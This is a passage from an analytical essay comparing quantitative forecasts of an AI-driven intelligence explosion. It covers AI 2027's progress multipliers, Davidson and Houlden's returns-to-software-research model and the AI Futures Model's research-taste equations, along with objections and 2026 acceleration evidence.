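If *x* is the number of years from an automated median researcher to a SAR, the general formula is

H = (10 + x) × [((10 + x)/10)² − 1]

where H is the human-only time from SAR to SIAR. The answer is very sensitive to *x*. If *x* is 1 year, H is 2.3 years. If *x* is 10, H is 60, and if *x* is 25, H is over 390. Since Kokotajlo and Lifland give *x* an 80 percent range from 1 to 25 years, their range for H runs from 2.3 to 380.

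Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same approach for the step from SIAR to ASI. They raise the distance from 1.25 jumps to 1.5 to allow for changing returns, and each jump multiplies cumulative research by 2.25. With the median inputs, people would need about 80 more years to make this step. Sampling from the full range of inputs gives a median of 95 years and an 80 percent range from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, though they find it conceivable that progress without more chips would slow drastically before ASI.

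### Converting human years to calendar time

If the multiplier stayed at 25 from SAR to SIAR, 19 human years would take 19/25, or 0.76, of a calendar year. In fact it rises as AI improves. Suppose it rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as research advances, so that each equal step of progress raises it by the same percentage. Adding up the time for all the steps gives

T = (H/m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

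where T is the calendar time and ln is the natural logarithm. From SAR to SIAR,

T = (19/25) × (1 − 0.1)/2.30 = 0.76 × 0.39 = 0.30 years

or about three and a half months. From SIAR to ASI,

T = (95/250) × (1 − 0.125)/2.08 = 0.38 × 0.42 = 0.16 years

or about two months. The last step requires five times as much human research as the one before it but takes about half as long. (If the multiplier rose exponentially with the date instead of with progress, the 19 years would take 0.19 of a year. The published medians match the version based on progress.)

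The first half of the research in each step takes most of the time because the multiplier is still low. Between SAR and SIAR, it takes about 76 percent. The length of a step therefore depends more on the starting multiplier than on the final one. Raising the SIAR's multiplier tenfold, from 250 to 2,500, would shorten the SAR-to-SIAR step only from 0.30 to 0.16 years, but starting at 10 instead of 25 would lengthen it to about 0.6 years.

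The human-only times are even more uncertain. With the multipliers unchanged, the range of 2.3 to 380 human years becomes roughly two weeks to six years. This range is too narrow because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept the multipliers fixed in their simulation, which they list as one of its limitations. The medians for the three steps add up to nine months, but the median time from superhuman coder to ASI is about a year because long delays are possible.

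Other forecasters doubted the multipliers more than the human-only times. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated that people would need a median of 11.5 years to get from SAR to SIAR, less than the 19 in the main forecast, but they expected the step to take a full calendar year. The ratio of these medians implies an average multiplier of about 12 over the whole step, compared with about 64 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

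### Objections

#### One number with several causes

A multiplier of 25 could come from the researchers' speed, number or quality, and the cause matters when conditions change. If a laboratory lost half its experiment compute, fast researchers who rely on running many experiments would slow down a lot, and more than researchers who get the same multiplier by choosing experiments well. A forecast with one number per milestone doesn't distinguish these cases. The step-by-step estimate for the SAR separates the causes, but the simulation uses only the product of their effects.

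Kokotajlo and Lifland defend direct judgements about particular levels of ability as a complement to models fitted to past data. Those models usually measure progress by efficiency, such as how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match a 2015 system. Another measure is how much more compute a 2015 algorithm would need to match a 2025 system. That number might be far larger, or infinite if the old algorithm could never do it. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where they think Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best programs.

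This is the main reason their forecast is faster than Davidson's models. In their central case, about 0.6 doublings of cumulative research make researchers five times as productive, which corresponds to returns to software research, r, of about 4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2. The argument for counting new abilities is reasonable and supports a value above the efficiency-based one, but it doesn't establish how far above. The value of 4 comes from combining the survey of researchers with the guess of five human years.

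#### Discoveries people could never make

The multiplier is relative to human researchers, but AI may eventually make discoveries that people would never have made. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the multiplier for such a discovery is infinite and say they are not sure how to handle this.

The method calculates the calendar time to a milestone by dividing the time people would need by the progress multiplier. This is a serious problem for discoveries that people would never make, because both quantities are then infinite and the division has no answer. The multiplier would be infinite whether AI took a week or a decade to make the discovery.

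In the AI 2027 scenario, the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading this as a loose average over some fields where it is 1,000, others where it is much higher and others where it is infinite. An ordinary average of those numbers would be infinite, so the million can only be a loose way of saying that progress is very fast. The forecast up to ASI avoids infinite multipliers by assuming that people would eventually reach ASI, but this assumption is harder to believe when the range extends to a million years.

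#### Steps that AI cannot speed up

Some critics apply Amdahl's law to the multiplier. They argue that if gathering data from people takes 10 percent of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can go at most ten times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the amount of each kind of work is not fixed. An AI that chose experiments ten times as informative would need only a tenth as many for the same progress, so the total time spent on each experimental step would also fall to a tenth, even for steps the AI could not speed up. They also expect AI-generated data to replace much of the data that now has to come from people.

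The reply is convincing for work that every experiment repeats, but less so for work that each new model needs once, such as a months-long training run, which good experiments beforehand do not shorten. The AI 2027 scenario mostly avoids this delay by having OpenBrain improve existing models after reaching the superhuman coder milestone, with little retraining from scratch. The reply also works only if AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments, well beyond the ability of the best people.

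### What Kokotajlo and Lifland later changed

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there is so little evidence. By then they had replaced the forecast with the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which calculates the pace of research from coding, research taste and compute instead of assigning a multiplier to each milestone.

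The new model puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because its developers now expect smaller speed-ups before AI research is fully automated. It replaces the superhuman coder milestone with the automated coder, an AI that could do the work of a project's entire coding staff. It keeps the SAR and SIAR and adds a milestone for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland now gives a 30 percent chance that AI will go from automated coder to ASI in under a year. In the 2025 forecast, the median time from superhuman coder to ASI was about a year.

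### Checking a multiplier against observed progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed all of these multipliers. AI companies have since begun to release measurements of how fast their models are improving, which could in principle be used to check at least the multipliers for AI that assists human researchers.

The most direct evidence concerns Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

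The progress multiplier in AI 2027 covers only software. Overall progress also depends on growth in training compute, which AI research did not accelerate, so for the pace of overall progress to double, the pace of software progress must have more than doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that software progress sped up perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. If AI caused all of that speed-up, Anthropic's multiplier would be 2.5 to 3, compared with the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder. The productivity of Anthropic's researchers would have had to rise even more. Assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimates that it would initially have taken a four- to ninefold rise to double the pace of overall progress. Sustaining the faster pace takes more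 and more labour as ideas get harder to find, so Cotra puts today's figure higher, at perhaps ten times.

OpenAI's figures show a much sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the results for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

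This ratio is not a progress multiplier of 7. It depends on how you draw the trend, and METR's range is 4 to 10, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Larger training runs also reduce the loss, whereas the multiplier compares two projects with the same computing power. Most importantly, the OpenAI record compares two periods, while the multiplier compares research with and without AI in the same period. Nobody observed OpenAI's researchers working without AI in 2026, so the record can't provide that comparison.

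The earlier period was also unusual. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A pseudonymous forum commenter, gw (2026), offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that doesn't involve AI speeding up the research. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model behind the change, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition.

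Suppose a laboratory's researchers make one unit of progress a year, but for two years none of it reaches a finished model. Over the next six months, the laboratory releases models that include those two units and the half unit made since. Its models improve by 2.5 units in half a year, five times the normal pace, even though its progress multiplier is 1 throughout.

Other measures make a sevenfold acceleration in AI research look less likely. Techkoll reports that two indexes of what finished models can do, one by Epoch AI and one by METR, show no break in trend when the loss began to fall faster. Anthropic released its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). METR found a less clear acceleration there, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact.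 Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

Loss can also fail to reflect progress because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable while barely changing their loss. A company could therefore have a high multiplier even if its loss curve were nearly flat.

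A speed-up in AI progress can be informative even when its cause is unclear. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If progress at Anthropic sped up and AI labour explains only part of it, each unit of research effort must have produced more improvement than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Attributing less of the speed-up to AI labour therefore lowers the estimate of today's multiplier but raises the estimate of how much improvement each unit of effort produces. In the AI 2027 forecast, that higher estimate would shorten the time humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next.

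## Converting every improvement into extra copies

Kokotajlo and Lifland had to judge the pace of research separately at each milestone. Davidson and Houlden make one such judgement, for the moment of full automation, and use a growth equation to calculate the pace after that. The equation tracks one quantity, the level of AI software, measured in copies of an AI researcher.

Software counts as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI. If an improvement makes the AI researchers faster or better instead, the modeller converts it into the number of extra copies that would have sped up progress by the same amount. For example, an improvement in research taste that helps as much as doubling the workforce counts as one doubling of software. The calculation doesn't use the task fraction, because AI does every task from the start.

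The simulation holds the supply of chips fixed. It also assumes that the company never pauses to let people understand or check what the AI is doing, and that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years.

### The doubling-time rule

The equations are the growth law from the first section, with AI labour proportional to software. Combining them gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^(p − β)

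where S is software and p is λa, the parallelisation penalty multiplied by the weight of labour in research. If the number of copies doubles overnight, the pace of progress doubles p times. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Since r, the returns to software research, equals p/β, the time needed for each doubling of software follows from the last:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

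Davidson and Houlden use a median of 0.3 for p, from λ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. They know of no good evidence for the value of λ. With p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, the exponent is 0.3 × (0.833 − 1) = −0.05, and 2^(−0.05) is 0.966, so each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. Other values of r give these changes:

| Returns to software research (r) | Change in doubling time at each doubling |
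|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer |
| 0.8 | 5% longer |
| 1.0 | none |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter |
| 2.5 | 12% shorter |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter |

Even if ideas never got harder to find, each doubling of software would take only 19 percent less time than the last, because twice as many copies multiply the pace by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The acceleration is therefore gentle at first. At r = 1.2, the pace would double only after 20 doublings of software, which is a millionfold improvement.

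### The speed-up at the start

The simulation begins with ASARA, a fully automated researcher that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies working at 30 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden chose a definition in the middle of the possible range. With a much weaker system, the simulation would start slowly and run for years, during which real laboratories would be adding chips that the model leaves out. A laboratory could build a much stronger system only after going through a large part of the intelligence explosion.

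The growth law gives an estimate of how much ASARA would speed up software progress:

30 times the copies: 30^0.3 = 2.8

30 times the speed: 30^0.5 = 5.5

both together: 2.8 × 5.5 = 15

Extra speed is worth more than extra copies because a faster researcher does not duplicate a colleague's work, so λ does not apply to speed. To match the 5.5-fold gain from speed, a laboratory would need about 290 times as many copies, since 290^0.3 is 5.5. ASARA is therefore equivalent to about 8,700 human-speed copies of each researcher, although it does only 900 times as much work. Counting 30 times the speed as only 30 times the copies would have given a speed-up of 900^0.3, or about 8.

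Other methods give answers both above and below 15. Kokotajlo and Lifland also used a survey of five employees, whose direct guesses imply a speed-up of 10 and whose guesses about separate gains imply 28. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with fewer researchers and less working time than today's laboratories but the same total computing power. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a large number of automated researchers to make much more.

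Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They spread the probability evenly over each doubling, so 2 to 4 is as likely as 16 to 32. The range is lower than most of the estimates because weaker AI will have sped up research before ASARA arrives and used up some of the easier improvements.

Turning the speed-up into dates also requires an estimate of the recent pace of software progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include gains made after the main training run, and then to three because they count each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of copies. An eightfold speed-up would shorten the three months to about 11 days.

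### Estimating the returns to software research

Whether progress then accelerates depends on r. Davidson and Houlden start from data on computer vision and adjust them five times.

| Step | Adjustment | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision data | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | reduced by judgement | 3 |
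| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The starting value is Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of computer vision researchers doubled. Its estimates for how efficiently other kinds of software run range from 0.8 doublings for chess programs and 1.1 for linear programming to 3.5 for problem solvers.

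The first adjustment is where research quality enters the model. The computer vision data measure how much more cheaply researchers could train a system of fixed ability. A laboratory can use the same improvement to train a better system on the chips it already has, which helps in two ways:

- The better system does more useful research with each unit of computing power. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.2 doublings of copies in this way, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.
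- Better training methods also make a system of given ability cheaper to run. Davidson and Houlden count this as another half doubling.

The totals are 1.7 from the experiments and 2.5 from the productivity studies. They give more weight to the experiments and choose 2.

The next step, which multiplies r by 1.45, covers fine-tuning, better prompting and software that helps a model use tools. The remaining steps lower r. Part of researchers' past success came from having more compute for experiments every year. They could also look for easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, which they can't do with a fixed stock of chips. To allow for this, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress on image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of ability fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months.

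The last step assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. If the limits are ten orders of magnitude away and r starts at 1.7, it falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of software progress. Davidson and Houlden allow for three orders of magnitude by 2030.

Whether progress accelerates depends largely on the factor of 2 for capability. The starting value and the other adjustments, including the final 30 percent reduction, multiply to about 0.6, so r is roughly 0.6 times the capability factor. The 1.7 from the machine-learning experiments would give an r of 1.0, the threshold for acceleration, and the 2.5 from human productivity would give 1.5. With no allowance for capability, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow.

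Davidson and Houlden check their estimate by counting only gains in how efficiently AI runs. They get a value between 1 and 2 and conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without better capabilities. This support is weaker than it seems because the check leaves out all three downward adjustments, which would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6.

On the other hand, computer vision may be the wrong starting point. Responding to an earlier version of the estimate in *All of Tom Davidson's Comments + Replies*, Ryan Greenblatt says he starts with a higher r because progress in language models looks faster. Epoch AI's preliminary work on language models also suggests a somewhat higher r, but Davidson and Houlden considered it too speculative to use. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that new experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. For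 now, the range of 0.4 to 3.6 allows for a threefold error in either direction and puts about 58 percent of the probability above 1.

### The ceiling

If r were fixed above 1, the equations would make software efficiency infinite in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume a limit on software efficiency, since no program would let a pocket calculator match a top expert. As in Davidson's earlier model, r falls steadily with each doubling of efficiency, and it reaches zero at the limit.

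This ends the acceleration long before software reaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range, progress would speed up for a little under two orders of magnitude and then slow down. If r started at 3.6, it would stay above 1 for almost three-quarters of the distance, or about eight orders of magnitude.

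Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above ASARA. They suppose that training ASARA takes 10^28 operations and estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years of learning, so ASARA's training could become about ten thousand times more efficient before it matched human learning. They allow two to six orders of magnitude for this gap and another four to ten for improvements beyond human learning.

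The largest of those improvements comes from giving the learner more data. A brain has about 10^14 connections but lives through only about 10^9 seconds in thirty years. That is far too little experience by the rule developers use for language models, which is about 20 pieces of data per connection. Davidson and Houlden guess that the gain from more data could be between 10 and 100,000 times. They also list gains from better teaching material, freedom from the brain's physical constraints and direct communication between copies. Multiplying their highest guesses gives 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

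A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper asked why they allowed a gain of 3 to 30 times for a fundamentally better learning algorithm, when nothing they wrote ruled out gains of 300 or 3 million times. Davidson answered that he had asked various people to guess and had others review the results. He agreed that this part of the estimate was especially ungrounded and that he had probably understated the uncertainty.

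### Results

The simulation draws thousands of combinations from these ranges. Davidson and Houlden report the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace:

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, which rounds the chances within one year to about 60 and 20 percent. About half of recent progress came from added computing power. The simulation adds none, so fitting three years of progress into one requires six years' worth of software progress.

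Lukas Finnveden explained these probabilities in the discussion under Davidson and Houlden's paper. If r were exactly 1, the pace of progress would stay constant, and three years of progress would fit into one whenever the initial speed-up was above 6. The median estimates are slightly higher, at 1.2 for r and 8 for the speed-up, so the chance is somewhat better than even. Ten years of progress in one year requires r to be well above 1 and the ceiling to be more than ten orders of magnitude away. Each condition is about as likely as not, but the ceiling must be somewhat further away still because progress slows before reaching it, so the chance of both is about one in five.

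The estimated chance of ten years of progress in one year depends heavily on guesses about the ceiling. It rose by about ten percentage points when Davidson raised the upper limit for gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. Davidson also gave a reason for lower estimates, because r might fall below 1 after a few orders of magnitude even if it starts high and the ceiling is far away.

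These results imply a slower intelligence explosion than the AI 2027 forecast does. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

Davidson and Houlden also tested two of their simplifications. One is that the main model does not shorten training runs as progress accelerates. In a variant, each time the pace of software progress doubles, the laboratory must halve the length of its training runs and give up one doubling of software to do so. The pace doubles only about once for every five doublings of software in a typical explosion, so this changes the results by at most two percentage points.

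The other simplification is that ASARA arrives all at once. In the second variant, AI's contribution builds up over five years while computing power grows. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent, even though earlier AI should use up some of the easy ideas. It rises because Davidson and Houlden changed the inputs. The main model reduced r and the distance to the ceiling to allow for earlier progress. The variant simulates that progress, so they removed the reductions, which raised the median r to 1.7. Davidson says that with unchanged inputs, a gradual build-up makes takeoff slower.

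### Faster progress when r is below 1

If r is below 1, software progress slows down after full automation, but from a much faster starting pace. Suppose ASARA speeds up software progress eightfold and r stays at 0.8. The first doubling takes 11 days, and each one after that takes 5 percent longer than the one before. Doublings would take three months again only after about 40 of them. Those 40 doublings would take four years, instead of the ten years they would take at three months each.

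Growth in computing power adds a more lasting speed-up. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, gives a formula for it in response to a point by Greenblatt, that automating AI research would speed up progress even without a software intelligence explosion. Suppose new chips let a laboratory run 1 percent more AI researchers. If r is 0.5, their work eventually makes software 0.5 percent better, so the laboratory can run another 0.5 percent. Those researchers improve software by a further 0.25 percent, and so on. The total increase in labour is

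1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

or 2 percent in this example. The feedback loop therefore doubles the effect of the new chips. At r = 0.8 it would multiply the effect by five. (Some versions of the formula write αr in place of r. There, α is the weight of labour and r is the return to labour and experiments together, so αr is the same quantity as Davidson and Houlden's r.)

Even without the feedback loop, automation also makes the workforce grow faster, because the supply of AI researchers grows with the supply of chips, and more training compute makes each of them more productive. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally and grow at the same rate before automation, and automation doubles the growth rate of labour. Research inputs then grow 1.5 times as fast. With r at 0.5, the feedback loop doubles that, so software improves three times as fast as before. With r at two-thirds,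 software improves 4.5 times as fast.

Davidson's quick guesses imply that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast and, if software accounts for half of all AI progress, that overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. This speed-up requires computing power to keep growing at its current rate. If chips stopped accumulating while r was below 1, progress would gradually slow towards a halt.

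Feedback from outside AI software could also make up for an r below 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds other fields of research to the loop, along with the extra research funding that a growing economy provides. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

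### Problems with a single scale

Putting every kind of improvement on one scale lets the model fit in four lines of code, but makes it hard to check against what happens in a lab. Another commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper said the model should at least separate efficiency from quality, and perhaps also training from running, and the speed of copies from their number. The same commenter pointed out that research skill goes out of date. An insight that works at today's scale may fail when systems are a hundred times larger, so researchers have to keep learning, and the model's single measure of software doesn't show how quickly they can.

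The scale also includes training data, which Davidson called one of the model's biggest weaknesses. AI researchers will not find another source as large and easy to use as the internet, although they could produce data aimed more directly at the skills AI lacks. Forethought, which published Davidson and Houlden's model, returned to the problem in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). When AI invents a new method, nobody has yet written about how to use it well, so AI may at first be worse than people at using it. AI can generate millions of examples to learn from, but that takes time and computing power.

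Forethought concludes that this will slow the early stages but not prevent acceleration, because every new method has roughly the same disadvantage. In the model, this delay would reduce the initial speed-up but leave r unchanged. If each new method instead needed more data than the last, r would fall too.

### Whether copies can stand in for quality

The most serious objection, raised by one commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper, is that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make discoveries each month that almost no number of ordinary researchers could match in the same time. If so, it makes no sense to ask how many copies of an ordinary researcher one of them is worth. The evidence behind r also comes entirely from human researchers, and nobody has observed what happens when much more capable ones join the field.

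The commenter imagined a person who could memorise and understand the whole internet. This person would approach research differently from everyone before them, and might find many easy ideas that others could hardly see. The rate at which ideas have become harder for ordinary people to find would then be a poor guide to this person's first year of work.

Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from better researchers, especially since a laboratory that already had very many copies would gain less from adding more. He also accepted that perhaps no number of average researchers could equal one genius. The model avoids that comparison by taking small steps. Suppose researchers who are one standard deviation better speed up progress by a factor of 1.5, and that three times as many ordinary researchers would do the same. Both comparisons are between realistic groups of people.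 The model then assumes that each further standard deviation speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5.

In this example, a researcher who speeds up progress tenfold is about 5.7 steps above average, since 1.5^5.7 is about 10. Each step triples the number of copies, so the model represents the researcher as about 500 copies. This number only expresses the tenfold speed-up in the model's units, so it doesn't matter that 500 average people could not do the same work.

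Davidson acknowledged that this requires two unrealistic assumptions. One is that more copies can substitute for higher quality. The other is that tripling the number of copies speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are, which would be false for real copies. He hopes the two roughly cancel. If most of the "copies" represent better researchers, the second assumption means that further gains in quality keep speeding up progress by the same factor, which may be true.

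The reply answers the objection that the conversion is meaningless, but does not show that the two errors are the same size. The accuracy of the conversion depends on whether a step in quality is still worth a factor of 1.5 above the human range. If the imagined reader of the internet is a good guide, later steps are worth more and the model is too slow. The model is too fast if better researchers soon run short of useful experiments, because later steps are then worth less. Davidson said that the argument about easy ideas gave a reason to expect larger steps. He suggested testing it by comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best, who would have the least competition for such ideas.

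### Checking the value of quality

In the same discussion, Davidson checked how much research speeds up in the model when researchers are more capable. He calculated that, with his median inputs, ten times the effective training compute makes research 4 times faster. This agrees with the earlier figures. If each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of copies, a tenfold gain counts as a hundredfold increase in copies, and 100^0.3 is about 4.

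Davidson then estimated the same quantity from different evidence, combining Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey on the value of top researchers with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute it takes to raise AI from a weaker human expert's level to a stronger one's. This gave a factor of only about 1.5 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Doubling effective compute would then be less useful than running twice as many copies, which Davidson thought must be wrong.

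Part of the discrepancy arose because Davidson mistakenly used 2.5, a figure that allows for the top researchers a real company already employs. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper pointed out that he needed the survey's original 6.25, because all of ASARA's copies improve together. Since 6.25 is the square of 2.5, the correction roughly squares the result, raising it from 1.5 to 2.2. At 2.2, doubling effective compute speeds up research by about 27 percent, slightly more than the 23 percent from doubling the number of copies.

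The corrected figure is still well below 4. The commenter thought the gap was acceptable because, with reasonable uncertainty about the inputs, the second method's 90 percent range would probably include 4. Davidson added that in Greenblatt's estimate, part of the extra compute goes to faster thinking and more copies, so putting all of it into quality would give more than 2.2.

Even so, the difference matters because r is so close to 1. If 4 is replaced with 2.2, a doubling in training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.1 doublings of copies instead of two, and the median r falls from 1.2 to about 0.7. If 2.2 covers only the gain in quality, the half doubling from using less compute to run each copy must be added, which brings r back to about 1.0. Either way, the median case would no longer accelerate after full automation.

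## Giving research quality its own variable

Davidson and Houlden's model measures how much better a researcher is by how many extra copies would speed up progress by the same amount. The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released in December 2025, has a separate variable for research taste. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, they call the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of taste. They also expect better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion.

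The model uses one set of equations for the whole period from today's AI to superintelligence. It measures coding by the fraction of tasks automated, which cannot exceed 100 percent, and research taste on a scale that extends beyond the level of the best human. Because these variables are separate, a laboratory can automate all its coding while people still choose the experiments, until AI taste overtakes theirs.

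### From coding tasks to software progress

In this model from the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute, E, along an S-shaped logistic curve. The curve would level off above 100 percent, so AI fully automates coding at a finite level of effective compute. METR's simpler model uses a similar curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it. The AI Futures Project's developers chose the higher ceiling because they expect AI eventually to do every coding task better than people.

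AI also keeps getting more efficient at a task after it first becomes able to do it:

efficiency on a task = starting efficiency × (E / E when AI could first do the task)^slope

labour on a task = human coders + efficiency × computing power running AI on the task

The laboratory divides its coders and its AI computing power among the tasks to get the most coding done. A CES function with an exponent of −2 then combines the tasks into one quantity of coding labour, so extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage in another. Even unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks could raise coding labour at most 32-fold at 90 percent automation and 1,000-fold at 99 percent. After full automation, coding labour grows with the AI's efficiency and the computing power available to run it.

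The remaining steps lead from coding labour to software progress:

coding input = (coding labour)^0.5

experiment throughput = (α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (coding input)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

research effort = T × experiment throughput

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

Experiment throughput is roughly the number of experiments the laboratory can complete in a given time. C is experiment compute, T is the average research taste of whoever chooses the experiments, and S is software efficiency. The exponent of 0.5 on coding labour is the parallelisation penalty, so a hundred times the labour counts as only ten times the coding input. The exponent of 0.65 on experiment compute means that ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to coding, and ρ, with a median of −0.155, sets how well one can replace the other. Multiplying S by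 training compute gives the new level of effective compute, which raises both coding efficiency and AI taste.

These equations follow a summary that a reader posted under the developers' announcement, after going through the model with two of them.

### Why coding labour reaches a ceiling

Because ρ is negative, (coding input)^ρ shrinks towards zero as coding input grows. The second term in the throughput formula then vanishes, leaving

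maximum throughput = α^(1/ρ) × C^0.65

Coding labour no longer appears in the formula. A laboratory still has to wait for experiments to run on its chips, no matter how many programmers it has.

The ceiling is very uncertain. The developers' 90 percent range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the pace without the extra labour. The table shows throughput for both ends of that range and for a ceiling of 20, about the middle on a logarithmic scale. Experiment compute stays fixed, and the other inputs are at their medians.

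| Coding labour | Throughput, ceiling of 2 | Throughput, ceiling of 20 | Throughput, ceiling of 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 1 million | 1.6 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 | 201 |

Gains from adding coding labour become small long before throughput reaches its ceiling. With a ceiling of 20, it takes about 63 times the original coding labour to double throughput and about 13,000 times the original to double it again. Taste has no such limit in these equations because it multiplies throughput from outside the CES formula, so doubling taste doubles research effort however much coding labour there is.

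More experiment compute raises the ceiling, but a laboratory in the model cannot move chips from coding to experiments when coding stops helping, because the model divides computing power between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed proportions. When a reader asked why the model didn't use the best division, one of the developers answered that it was unclear what "best" should mean. A laboratory that wanted the strongest model at the end of the year would use all its computing power for experiments and then, on some day, switch all of it to training. The fixed proportions are a reasonable simplification for today's companies, but they make the model's results a little too pessimistic once a laboratory has more automated coders than it can use.

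### The scale of research taste

In this model, taste is the value a laboratory gets from each experiment it runs. The median human researcher has a taste of 1. Taste among human researchers follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5.

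AI moves along the same scale. Its position, in standard deviations, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, so its taste rises as a power of effective compute:

AI taste = constant × E^m

The exponent m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. In Lifland's median case, m is 0.248, so a tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up by about 1.35 standard deviations and makes its taste 1.8 times as valuable.

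| AI's position on the human scale | Taste | Effective compute, relative to AI at the human median |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 1 | 1 |
| 3.1 standard deviations above (99.9th percentile) | 3.7 | 200 |
| 6.2 standard deviations above | 14 | 38,000 |
| 9.3 standard deviations above | 51 | 7 million |

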